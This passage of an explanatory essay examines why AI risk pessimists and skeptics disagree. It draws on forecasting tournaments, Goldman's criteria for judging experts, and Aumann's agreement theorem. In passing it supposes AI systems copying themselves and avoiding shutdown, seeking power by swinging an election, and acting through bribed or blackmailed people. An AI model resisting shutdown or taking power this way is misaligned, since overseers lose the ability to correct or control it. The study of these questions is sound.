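The gap is now 19 points, and learning the answer to the question would close 5.75 points of it on average, or about 30%. The report would push the two further apart, and they expect to end up closer only because it will probably not appear. A question that would widen the gap on average has a negative value of discrimination.

The logic is the same in the actual study, but it measured both values on a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

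### The best cruxes

None of the real questions came near 30%. The strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Each side had 11 people, and for 49 of the 121 pairs of opponents this question would close more of the gap than any other. But a typical pair disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, and the question would close only about 5% of that gap, or a little over one point.

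As in the invented example, most of the expected agreement comes from the case where METR finds nothing. The median concerned participant would then drop from 25% to about 23%. If METR did report these abilities, the median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, but gave such a report only a 1% chance. The concerned group disagreed about whether the report would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would be relieved that testers had caught the problem in time.

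The two camps mostly differed on which developments would change their forecasts. The concerned group would learn most from a possible solution to the alignment problem, a war between major powers, or the results of METR's tests. The skeptics were more interested in progress toward technologies capable of killing everyone, and in signs of AI seeking power, such as an AI system swinging an election on its own initiative. Both camps gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had studied the problem carefully would accept. If one appeared, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs.

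For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics wanted to know whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would reach 5% by 2030. The concerned group wanted to know whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the alignment researchers would ignore the result, so it would probably widen the gap between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think these preferences are more likely to reflect trust than tribalism, since someone whose judgment you trust has probably learned something you would want to know if they change their mind.

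Several popular topics did not matter. The median person in both groups would not change their estimate of the risk at all if they learned that American economic growth had averaged 4% a year, or that the government had started requiring tests before AI systems are released. These were ten-minute forecasts, and some of the questions may have been badly worded. For example, both groups cared about whether AI systems tend to seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals, but four published demonstrations of this would not change either group's estimate. Some participants thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce.

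This doesn't rule out the second explanation. No single question in the study accounts for much of the gap, but several together might explain more. The organisers never asked what people would think if, say, METR's tests and an AI-influenced election both came out badly. The updates were also small partly for mathematical reasons. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of rising to 1%, because their expected future estimate would then be above 0.1%. And at least half of the concerned group did find a question that mattered to them individually. It was about as informative as asking about an event with a 20% chance that would lower someone's estimate from 25% to about 6% if it happened, and raise it to about 30% if it didn't.

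### Expectations beyond 2030

The evidence is much stronger for the third explanation, that the camps expected different things in the longer run. They did agree that AI would probably outdo people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with a median forecast of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group.

The two camps disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future and hold at least as much power over humans as humans now have over other species. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

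The skeptics expected AI to be better than humans at nearly all mental work by 2100, so a 400-year delay seems odd. They explained that the remaining few per cent of tasks could be important and slow to automate, as the last stages of self-driving have been, and that robots would lag behind software. They also thought people might choose not to use powerful AI widely. Their median estimate of the chance of that by 2100 was 20.4%, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The concerned group expected human-level AI to speed up AI research. They also doubted that such AI would need robots, since it could act through computers or through people it had bribed or blackmailed.

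The timing affects the totals for a wider set of bad outcomes: human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in how people rate their lives. Over the next thousand years, the camps give these a similar chance, but they expect them at very different times:

| Median chance of at least one bad outcome | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
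| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The periods don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.)

The similar totals of 30% and 40% are good evidence that the skeptics are not complacent about AI, but weak evidence that the two camps fear the same outcomes. Before 2100, the skeptics' medians for extinction were 0.03% if people misuse AI to cause it, 0.02% if AI causes it intentionally and 0.01% if AI causes it by accident, so nearly all of their 7.6% must come from lesser disasters. The concerned group gave 12% to intentional extinction by AI alone. The skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group to human misuse of AI making life much worse, at 4% against 2%.

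Expectations about the economy follow the same pattern. The concerned group's median chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. The highest estimate among the skeptics was below the lowest in the concerned group. But such growth would not settle much of the disagreement, because ten of the 22 participants would become more worried and eight less worried. Some would take it as proof that AI was very powerful, and others as proof that people had managed to keep very powerful AI under control.

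### Differences in worldview

The fourth explanation is about differences that extend beyond AI. The camps started from different precedents and trusted different kinds of reasoning. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this isn't a worldview unless people reason the same way about other subjects. A person who trusts long arguments only when they end in an AI catastrophe may just be attached to the conclusion. Another reader argued, more charitably, that because AI has never caused anything like extinction, skeptics can simply point to history, while anyone predicting a break with history has to explain how it would happen, which takes several steps. A third replied that this may be so, but long arguments about the future are usually wrong,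 whatever the reason for making them.

The collaboration did not test how its participants reason about other subjects, but the tournament provides some evidence. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This suggests an outlook that extends beyond AI, though not necessarily a preference for theory. The pattern could also come from belonging to a community that worries about all these dangers. Existential risk is a major concern in the effective altruism movement, and 42% of the tournament's experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

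### How far to trust the results

Twenty-two people is a very small sample. With 11 in a group, each median is a single person's answer, and few of the differences between cruxes were large enough to rule out chance. The main finding, that the gap between the groups lasted, doesn't depend on how the cruxes ranked.

The selection of participants matters more. Because the organisers chose people for disagreeing, the size of the gap does not measure how divided experts are in general. This selection also made convergence less likely. The skeptics had been through the tournament and still put the chance of extinction below 1%, so anyone persuaded by the tournament's arguments would not have qualified. People with unsettled opinions might have changed their minds more.

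Open Philanthropy funds work on reducing AI risk, and its staff helped choose the concerned participants and some of the skeptics' reading. If this biased the project, it probably did so by strengthening the case for concern, yet the skeptics hardly changed their views. Skeptics also spent more than twice as much time on the project as the concerned group, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The concerned group had no equivalent course on the case against worrying. The project was therefore a better test of whether skeptics can be persuaded than of whether concerned people can.

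Finally, nobody knows who was right. The ultimate question concerns 2100, and most of the cruxes have deadlines in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025.

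## Judging whether optimists and pessimists are epistemic peers

Equal accuracy on 38 questions doesn't show that the two groups are epistemic peers about AI catastrophe, because those questions were about smaller, nearer-term things, such as test scores and the price of hydrogen. To compare their judgment about catastrophe itself, an outsider has to look for less direct signs of competence.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five things a novice can check when two experts contradict each other: the arguments each one gives, how many other experts agree with them, how qualified judges rate them (including through credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that such checks reliably lead a novice to a better justified opinion,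 but grants that the alternative, settling the issue yourself, is extremely unpromising when the experts have training you lack.

### Arguments, agreement and credentials

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. A claim that a certain training method gives AI systems hidden goals is esoteric for most people, but much of the argument about AI catastrophe concerns far less esoteric questions, such as whether societies usually respond to danger in time. Outsiders can therefore follow more of this dispute than of one between two cancer specialists, though they will find its arguments harder to weigh than to follow.

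When a novice can't assess the experts' premises, Goldman suggests looking at how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every point and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't judge how good the answers are. Quick and fluent replies are a poor guide, since they may only show practice at debating. By this standard, the two sides in the 2023 collaboration were nearly even, although the skeptics did slightly worse because they overlooked the argument that survival requires many things to go right.

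Counting the experts on each side is risky because their opinions may not be independent. Suppose that one expert, X, believes a claim H, and that another, Y, agrees. Goldman shows that the likelihood ratio of the two opinions together is a product of two fractions:

[P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y agrees | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes H, H is false)]

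Suppose expert X would believe hypothesis H 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Learning that X believes H then doubles the odds that H is true. If Y is just as reliable and works independently, learning that both believe H quadruples the odds. But if Y goes along with X nine times in ten whether or not H is true, Y's agreement adds nothing. For this reason, Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

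A head count wouldn't favour either camp. The median AI researcher in the large surveys put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, far above the typical skeptic's estimate in the collaboration and far below the typical concerned participant's. Members of each camp also read and talk to one another, so counting them overstates how many independent judgments support each view.

Credentials do little to separate the camps either. Hinton and LeCun have equally good ones and disagree completely. A doctorate in machine learning is evidence that someone can build and study learning systems, and the title of superforecaster is evidence of short-range accuracy, but neither shows that someone can predict unprecedented disasters. The word "expert" is also used loosely. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that about 500 people applied to join the 2022 tournament, some through the organisers' professional networks,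 and that research assistants then judged who was an expert in what. He called the result a convenience sample, meaning the people who happened to be available and interested.

### Track records

A novice can't check an expert's answer when the expert gives it, but can sometimes check it later. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130. Only astronomers can say today whether the prediction is right, but on the day anyone in the city will be able to see whether the eclipse happens. Novices can likewise check forecasts on the tournament's short-range questions once the outcomes are known.

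The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (September 2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened. Three are scores on standard tests of competition mathematics (MATH), knowledge of many subjects (MMLU) and comprehension of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

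| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Neither group expected these results, but the experts were less surprised by every one of them. Each ratio is a likelihood ratio that compares two claims: that the experts had the better picture of AI progress, and that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the ratios could simply be multiplied:

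2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who began with no preference between the groups would then be over 98% confident in the experts' picture.

But the results were not independent, because all four came from AI systems improving faster than either group expected. In the extreme case, every possible future with an Olympiad gold by 2025 would also have had the high test scores. The chance of all four results would then equal the chance of the gold alone, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, so the four results together would favor the experts by a factor of 3.7. The dependence was probably not perfect, but a factor of two to four is a much better estimate than 65. A factor of three would take someone from 50% to 75% confidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

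The climate questions are a reason to discount even that. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts had expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters 0.32 million, but they removed 0.01 million. The experts were less accurate both times. Perhaps people who specialise in a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly. That would have helped the experts on AI and hurt them on climate, even if they had no special insight into either.

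Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, too little to rule out chance. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly.

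Forecasters can earn good scores by expecting things to go on much as before. That is usually sensible, but it is least useful when a technology breaks with the past, and the camps disagree partly about whether AI will do so. Karger sees reasons to trust both groups, since superforecasters have shown that they are accurate in ordinary times, while specialists may be better guides if AI is changing the world so fast that only people at the frontier can keep up.

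These comparisons are between experts and superforecasters, who match the pessimists and optimists only roughly, since many AI experts are optimists. A more direct test compares participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The sample could have been too small to detect a weak correlation, but it was probably large enough to detect a strong one.

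Because the 38 questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and energy, the overall result does not rule out a link between concern about AI and accuracy on AI questions alone. Two other findings make such a link unlikely. Before most of the answers were known, the organisers compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and Karger says their short-range forecasts hardly differed. Karger and colleagues also found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. If worried and unworried people predict much the same things for the next few years, an outsider cannot use their short-range records to decide which of them to believe about 2100.

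The question about extinction is even harder to score. Superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave it 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.9962 / 0.97, or about 1.03. Forecasters could in principle prove their skill on other rare events. In the interview, Karger asked the host to estimate the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. The host guessed less than one in a million, then revised the guess to one in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000. The hint helped, but it relied on death records for lightning and stings, and no such records exist for AI extinction.

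### Knowledge of the subject

Knowledge is another sign of competence, and each camp suspects the other of lacking it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied, about 10%. Field asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Among the safety ideas, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

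People who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers to that statement.

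Field suggests that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety and perhaps to make a career of it, which would produce the same correlation between familiarity and concern. Knowing a subject's vocabulary is also not evidence that its claims are true. People who can define astrological terms, for example, are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology.

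A handful of people may account for most of the correlation. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, and their average scores on the statements are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered that part. On a five-point scale, they agreed about 1.7 points less than everyone else that the risks are overstated. If they were also nearly two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is plausible for people who work on the subject, those seven alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the others. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

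If knowledge produces concern, teaching people about the risks should make them more worried. Field gave each participant one of four short passages at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, served as a comparison. Answers shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the passages had any effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge produces concern, because people can't learn a subject in five minutes and only 87 participants reached this stage, about 22 per passage.

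Some evidence from longer exposure suggests that knowledge is not a powerful cause of concern. The skeptics' average estimate fell during the 2023 collaboration, and in the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. But months of argument had already failed to persuade those skeptics, so knowledge could still have a moderate effect on more open-minded people. A better test would give a proper course to a random half of a large group of researchers and compare the two halves a year later.

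Neither side has all the relevant knowledge. The most concerned participants knew slightly less than the others about machine learning, and the safety researchers were weakest on its harder ideas. Someone who knows why a machine might resist being switched off may be a poor judge of whether today's methods could lead to such a machine, and the reverse is just as possible. People inside the laboratories may also have unpublished knowledge that a survey of vocabulary would not measure.

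### Interests and selection

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of research on cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports on research sponsored by non-profit organisations, compared with 5% when a drug company was the sponsor. Goldman is more concerned about biases that affect a whole field, since its members will then confirm one another's mistakes. For example, researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders.

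Pessimists and optimists both have interests that could bias their judgment. If AI catastrophe turned out to be very unlikely, AI safety researchers would lose funding, status and much of the purpose of their careers. Optimists who work at AI companies have salaries and shares that depend on governments letting development continue, and an academic who has spent decades on machine learning has reason to hope that it isn't dangerous. Superforecasters have less money at stake, but they value their reputation for staying calm when others get carried away, and giving a high probability of catastrophe would put that reputation at risk.

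People are more credible when they speak against their interests. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to issue a warning. Warnings from staff who stay at a laboratory are harder to interpret, because they also advertise how powerful its products are. On the other side, the concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the collaboration went against their own field's interests, though the changes were small. No equivalent of the drug study shows which camp's interests distort its opinions more, so an outsider has no good reason to discount only one camp.

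A camp can also be unrepresentative when all its members are honest. If a thousand students read the arguments about AI and come away with widely different opinions, and the fifty most worried become safety researchers, the profession will be nearly unanimous. But an outsider who already knew the thousand students' opinions would learn nothing more from that unanimity. Superforecasters are selected differently, by their answers to forecasting questions, and if those questions favor people who expect little change, the group will contain a lot of such people.

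Contrary to what critics assume, selection may have made the tournament experts' median too low for the field. Karger points out that people even more worried than those experts may have decided they had no time to take part.

About 37 of the tournament's 89 experts (42%) had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with about 7 of the 80 superforecasters (9%). Critics of the tournament often cite the experts' ties to the movement. The difference is real and large, but it shows less than they suggest. The 42% includes experts on nuclear war and pandemics, so the share among the 30 or so AI experts could be higher or lower. Attending a meetup also doesn't make someone a member of the movement. And because the organisers recruited partly through their own networks, the figure describes this sample and not AI experts in general.

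People who meet socially pick up one another's opinions as well as their arguments, so there is good reason to treat the experts' estimates as partly connected. The same applies to the superforecasters' community, whose influence a survey question about effective altruism wouldn't measure.

### When the standards are part of the dispute

Goldman's checks work best if both sides agree about what would show competence. The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that in many real disputes the two sides don't agree about this, so there may be no clear answer to whether an opponent is a peer.

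Elga compares an easy case with a hard one. If you and a friend get different answers to a long multiplication, you can set your own working aside and still judge your friend's arithmetic by their training and past results. In the hard case, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion, but she still thinks Beth is wrong about whether humans have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. She therefore thinks Beth is probably wrong about abortion too.

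Ann seems to be cheating, because Beth disputes those views as well. Elga answers that if Ann sets aside the whole cluster of disputed views, she no longer has any definite opinion of Beth's judgment, so she can't say whether Beth is a peer. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but she has also set aside the question of whether mathematical ability helps people answer ethical questions.

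The dispute about AI is similar in some ways. A pessimist may respect people who took AI seriously before it was fashionable and who can follow a long theoretical argument to an uncomfortable conclusion, while an optimist may respect people with well-tested forecasts who have seen earlier waves of AI hype come to nothing. The scores from 2025 don't settle which standard is better. A pessimist can point to the four AI results and an optimist to the tie over all 38 questions. Which is the better guide depends on whether AI will behave like other technologies, and the camps disagree about that too.

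This reasoning could easily become an excuse for listening only to people who already agree with you. Elga replies that everyone should still consider opposing arguments with an open mind, and that the problem arises only when people disagree very deeply. If Ann and Beth shared most of their political views and differed only about abortion and a few related issues, Ann could use their common ground to judge Beth, and might well have to count her as a peer. The AI camps are closer to this milder case. They mostly want the same things and make similar predictions about what AI will be able to do by 2100, so they can at least compare their competence on separate parts of the question.

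### Where the camps are near peers

According to Karger, the tournament's debates about AI catastrophe centred on how fast AI would progress, whether people would manage to align it with human values, and whether they would choose to use dangerous systems.

The two groups are near peers on the speed of AI progress, with a modest advantage for the experts. The experts expected advanced AI, which the tournament defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected it by 2060. The experts expected an AI system to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. These differences are not huge, and the four AI results are a reason to favor the experts' dates by a factor of two to four in the odds. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped make AI risk an academic subject,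 will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

Safety researchers know more about how an AI system's goals could go wrong, and other machine learning researchers know at least as much about how current systems learn. An outsider should usually defer to each group on what it has studied. But judging whether alignment methods will work on systems far more capable than today's requires a prediction, and neither group has a record of getting such predictions right.

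AI expertise helps least in predicting how society will respond. Training in machine learning doesn't teach anyone how governments behave under threat, how quickly businesses adopt new tools, or how hard it would be to kill everyone. Superforecasters have relevant experience, but mostly with forecasts that look a year or two ahead. This is also one of the largest disagreements between the two groups. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this points to a major reason they disagree about risk, because rapid growth would mean that powerful AI was spreading through the economy quickly, while slow growth would leave more time for regulation. Karger also notes that economists still disagree about how much the internet contributed to growth over the past 30 years.

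An outsider should therefore treat the camps as about equally reliable on society's response and on whether future alignment methods will work, because there is no good evidence that either is more reliable. In the restaurant bill case, a long record showed that the two friends were equally reliable. Without such a record for the camps, a few years of relevant results could overturn the outsider's judgment.

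## Whether failing to agree shows that someone reasons badly

If neither camp is clearly the better judge, it is surprising that months of discussion left them so far apart. It is more surprising because the game theorist Robert Aumann proved, in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), that two people who meet certain conditions cannot knowingly hold different credences about anything, even if their evidence is quite different. If those conditions describe good reasoning, someone in the AI debate must be reasoning badly.

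### Aumann's theorem

The theorem has three conditions. First, the two people have a common prior, so they would believe the same things if they had the same evidence. Second, both update on their evidence correctly, as the odds formula describes. Third, their credences are common knowledge, which means each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Aumann notes that two people who tell each other their credences and trust each other meet the third condition.

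Aumann gives an example with four possible states, which we can picture as four cups in a row. A ball is equally likely to be under any of them, and Alice and Bob want to know whether it is under an end cup (1 or 4). Alice learns which half of the row the ball is in, and Bob learns only whether it is under cup 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The ball is under cup 1.

Alice hears "left half", which leaves cups 1 and 2, so her credence in an end cup is 1/2. Bob hears "not cup 4", which leaves cups 1, 2 and 3, so his credence is 1/3. Alice knows that Bob must have heard "not cup 4", so she knows his credence is 1/3. Bob knows that Alice's credence would be 1/2 whichever half she had heard. They both know they disagree, and neither has made a mistake.

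This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their credences are not yet common knowledge. For all Bob knows, the ball is under cup 3. In that case Alice would have heard "right half" and couldn't tell whether Bob's credence was 1/3 or 1. So Bob does not know that Alice knows his credence.

Now suppose they talk. Alice says "1/2", and Bob learns nothing from this. Bob says "1/3", which makes it public that the ball is not under cup 4. If Alice had heard "right half", she would now be sure the ball is under cup 3 and would lower her estimate to 0. Instead she says "1/2" again, so Bob rules out cup 3 and raises his own estimate to 1/2.

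The general proof works in much the same way. When credences are common knowledge, there is some set of possibilities, S, that both people publicly accept (here, cups 1 and 2). Alice's credence is the same whichever possibility in S is the true one, so a person who knew only that the truth was somewhere in S would have that credence too. The same is true of Bob's. If they have the same prior, this gives:

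Alice's credence = P(claim | S) = Bob's credence

### How much talking it takes

In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that if the conditions hold and each person's information can take only finitely many forms, two people who keep swapping credences will always end up agreeing. They also showed how to construct cases in which the two seem stuck, repeating the same conflicting credences as many times as you like, before they suddenly agree.

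Perhaps, then, honest people disagree only because life is short. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find something like this and found the opposite. If Alice and Bob take turns stating their current credences, they can expect to be within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after at most this many messages:

1 / (δ × ε²)

The limit is 64 messages for a 75% chance that two people get within 25 percentage points of each other, and 1,000 messages for a 90% chance that they get within 10. It is the same however much they know. A typical pair of opponents in the 2023 collaboration differed by more than 20 points. They can't have exchanged anywhere near 1,000 estimates, but they did exchange arguments for weeks, and arguments should convey more than bare numbers.

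Real conversations also differ from Aumann's in that hardly anyone expects an opponent's next estimate to match their own on average. Aaronson imagines Bob giving a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replying that she thinks it is 90%. If Aumann's conditions hold, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because Bob will treat her number as a summary of everything she knows, and she can't predict whether he will then adjust it up or down based on what he knows. But a concerned participant in the collaboration who had just said 25% would have been very naive to expect the next skeptic to say 25% too.

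This predictability is stronger evidence that the conditions did not hold than the lack of agreement is. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 2023) shows that almost any finite series of credences could begin a conversation between two perfectly rational people. For instance, both could say 1/4 several times and then both jump to 3/4. The only exception is when someone claims to be absolutely certain and the other person doesn't immediately agree. So a list of the estimates that participants gave over eight weeks could not show that anyone was irrational.

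### Cowen and Hanson's charge of dishonesty

The economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that most of Aumann's conditions can be weakened, in reply to the obvious objection that nobody meets them. People don't have to be sure that they heard each other correctly or that the other person is sincere. If they think the chance of a misunderstanding or insincerity is small, it can justify only a small difference of opinion. They can also be biased, as long as some part of them treats their first impressions as data to correct, the way a sensible chief executive treats reports from unreliable staff.

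The argument in "Are Disagreements Honest?" depends on people sharing a common prior, so Cowen and Hanson ask what difference in priors would explain ordinary disagreements. They answer that people start out believing they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and in another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People's opinions also depend on accidents, such as their mood when they first heard about a subject. If everyone then trusts their own opinion more because it is their own, they will keep finding things to disagree about.

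Cowen and Hanson call such disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break a rule they apply to everyone else, not that they lie about what they believe. For example, we complain when a manager decides, without any particular evidence, that they are the best person to give an important presentation, but we make the same kind of assumption when we disagree with someone as well informed as we are.

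They also estimate how rare the exceptions must be. Suppose that a fraction f of N people follow the rule, and that each person has C conversations long enough for two such people to recognise each other. The number of pairs who no longer disagree in this self-favouring way should then be about:

f² × C × N / 2

If one in 10,000 of two million academics follows the rule, and each academic has a thousand long conversations, there should be ten pairs who both follow it and have stopped disagreeing with each other. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart from some cult-like relationships in which people have another reason to agree. This is weak evidence, because two academics who had quietly stopped disagreeing would be easy to miss. Cowen and Hanson also admit that their broader case is informal, and their conclusion is tentative.

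Cowen and Hanson's explanation fits some of what people say about AI. Pessimists sometimes attribute optimism to complacency, and optimists sometimes attribute pessimism to groupthink, while both attribute their own views to the arguments. But even if the explanation is right about most disagreements, an outsider can't use it to choose a side, because people on either side could be favouring themselves.

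### Whether priors may differ

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, points out that economists treat preferences as personal but not probabilities, even though the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. This raises the question of why people should not have different priors too.

Unlike a preference for tea over coffee, near certainty that the earth is flat is a mistake. If every prior were reasonable, almost every belief would be too, as Cowen and Hanson point out. Aaronson accepts this but doubts that there is exactly one reasonable prior, and on AI he seems right. Before looking at any evidence about AI in particular, someone might expect it to resemble earlier technologies, which people learned to manage, or earlier arrivals of a more intelligent species, which often went badly for other species. Neither starting point is silly,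 and the rules of probability don't determine how much weight each deserves.

A harder question is why you should trust your own prior once you know that other people have different ones. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, purely because of their priors. Hanson asks what each would have believed before knowing which prior they would get. If q stands for those earlier beliefs and p for the prior the astronomer ended up with, consistency requires that for any event E:

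q(E | I get prior p) = p(E)

Getting that prior has to be evidence for what it favours. Suppose an astronomer admits that the two priors could just as easily have been switched, whatever the size of the universe. Then the formula can hold only if the priors are the same. To keep a different prior, the astronomer has to believe that it came from a more reliable process. Ordinary heredity isn't such a process, because if there were a gene for optimism, neither you nor your sister would be more likely to inherit it in a world where optimism was justified.

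Hanson's argument is uncomfortable for both AI camps. If someone admits that they would probably have joined the other camp had they been more cheerful or taken a different first job, they need a reason to think their temperament or job led them toward the truth. Aaronson replies that working out what you would believe with another person's prior is very different from adopting that prior, and that having a particular prior is part of being a particular person. That may explain why people keep their priors, but it gives them little reason to think those priors are accurate. Even someone who accepts Hanson's argument can't tell from it which camp is further off, though, because it doesn't specify which prior people should share.

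### What people don't know about each other, and can't compute

Lederman shows in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that people can share a prior, update on it correctly, have common knowledge of each other's credences, and still disagree. Aumann's proof rules this out only by also assuming that they have common knowledge of which prior they share and of the fact that everyone updates on it correctly. Without such extra assumptions, open disagreement doesn't show that people have different priors. Morris had argued that it does, because apparently rational people often disagree openly and common priors would make this impossible.

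It would also be hard to tell from a questionnaire whether the camps' priors differ. The questionnaire might ask optimists what they believe, what they think pessimists believe, what they think pessimists think optimists believe, and so on. But Lipman (2003) proved in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* that as long as the two sides regard the same things as possible, some model with a common prior will fit all the answers, for any finite number of levels.

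Experimental evidence suggests that distrust alone can keep people from agreeing. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) gave participants enough information to reach agreement, but the participants kept disagreeing. They used information they saw directly but discounted information they had to infer from other people's choices, which suggests that they were too skeptical of others' ability to make decisions. Another forecaster's probability of AI catastrophe is also information filtered through someone else's judgment. Discounting was a mistake in the experiment, but it's harder to say how much discounting would be a mistake with AI, because nobody has a track record on the main question.

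Real people also can't work out everything that follows from what they know. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets reasoners with limited computing power imitate ideal ones, but the work it takes grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). For a 90% chance of getting within 10 points of each other (δ = ε = 0.1), that expression equals a billion, so the procedure is far too slow to use, as Aaronson acknowledges.

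Limited computing power may not fully excuse a failure to agree, though. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers people who would like to be ideal reasoners but can't do all the calculations. If they agree that their estimates pass certain easy consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree about how large someone's errors are on average. That brings the AI camps back to whether they are peers, where they have little evidence and are tempted to favour themselves.

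### Which conditions failed in the AI studies

The tournament and the collaboration did not test Aumann's conditions, but their results give some indication of which ones failed.

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| People know each other's credences | Failed in part in the tournament, where the most worried participants overestimated how worried others were. The collaboration came closer, because opponents talked one to one and summarised each other's views. |
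| People trust each other's reasoning | Failed. Seven of nine skeptics would have ignored a change of mind by leading alignment researchers. |
| Common prior | Probably failed. The camps started from different precedents and trusted different kinds of argument, although different evidence might explain part of this. |
| Correct updating | Unknown. In 2030 it will be possible to compare how participants react to events with how they said they would react. |

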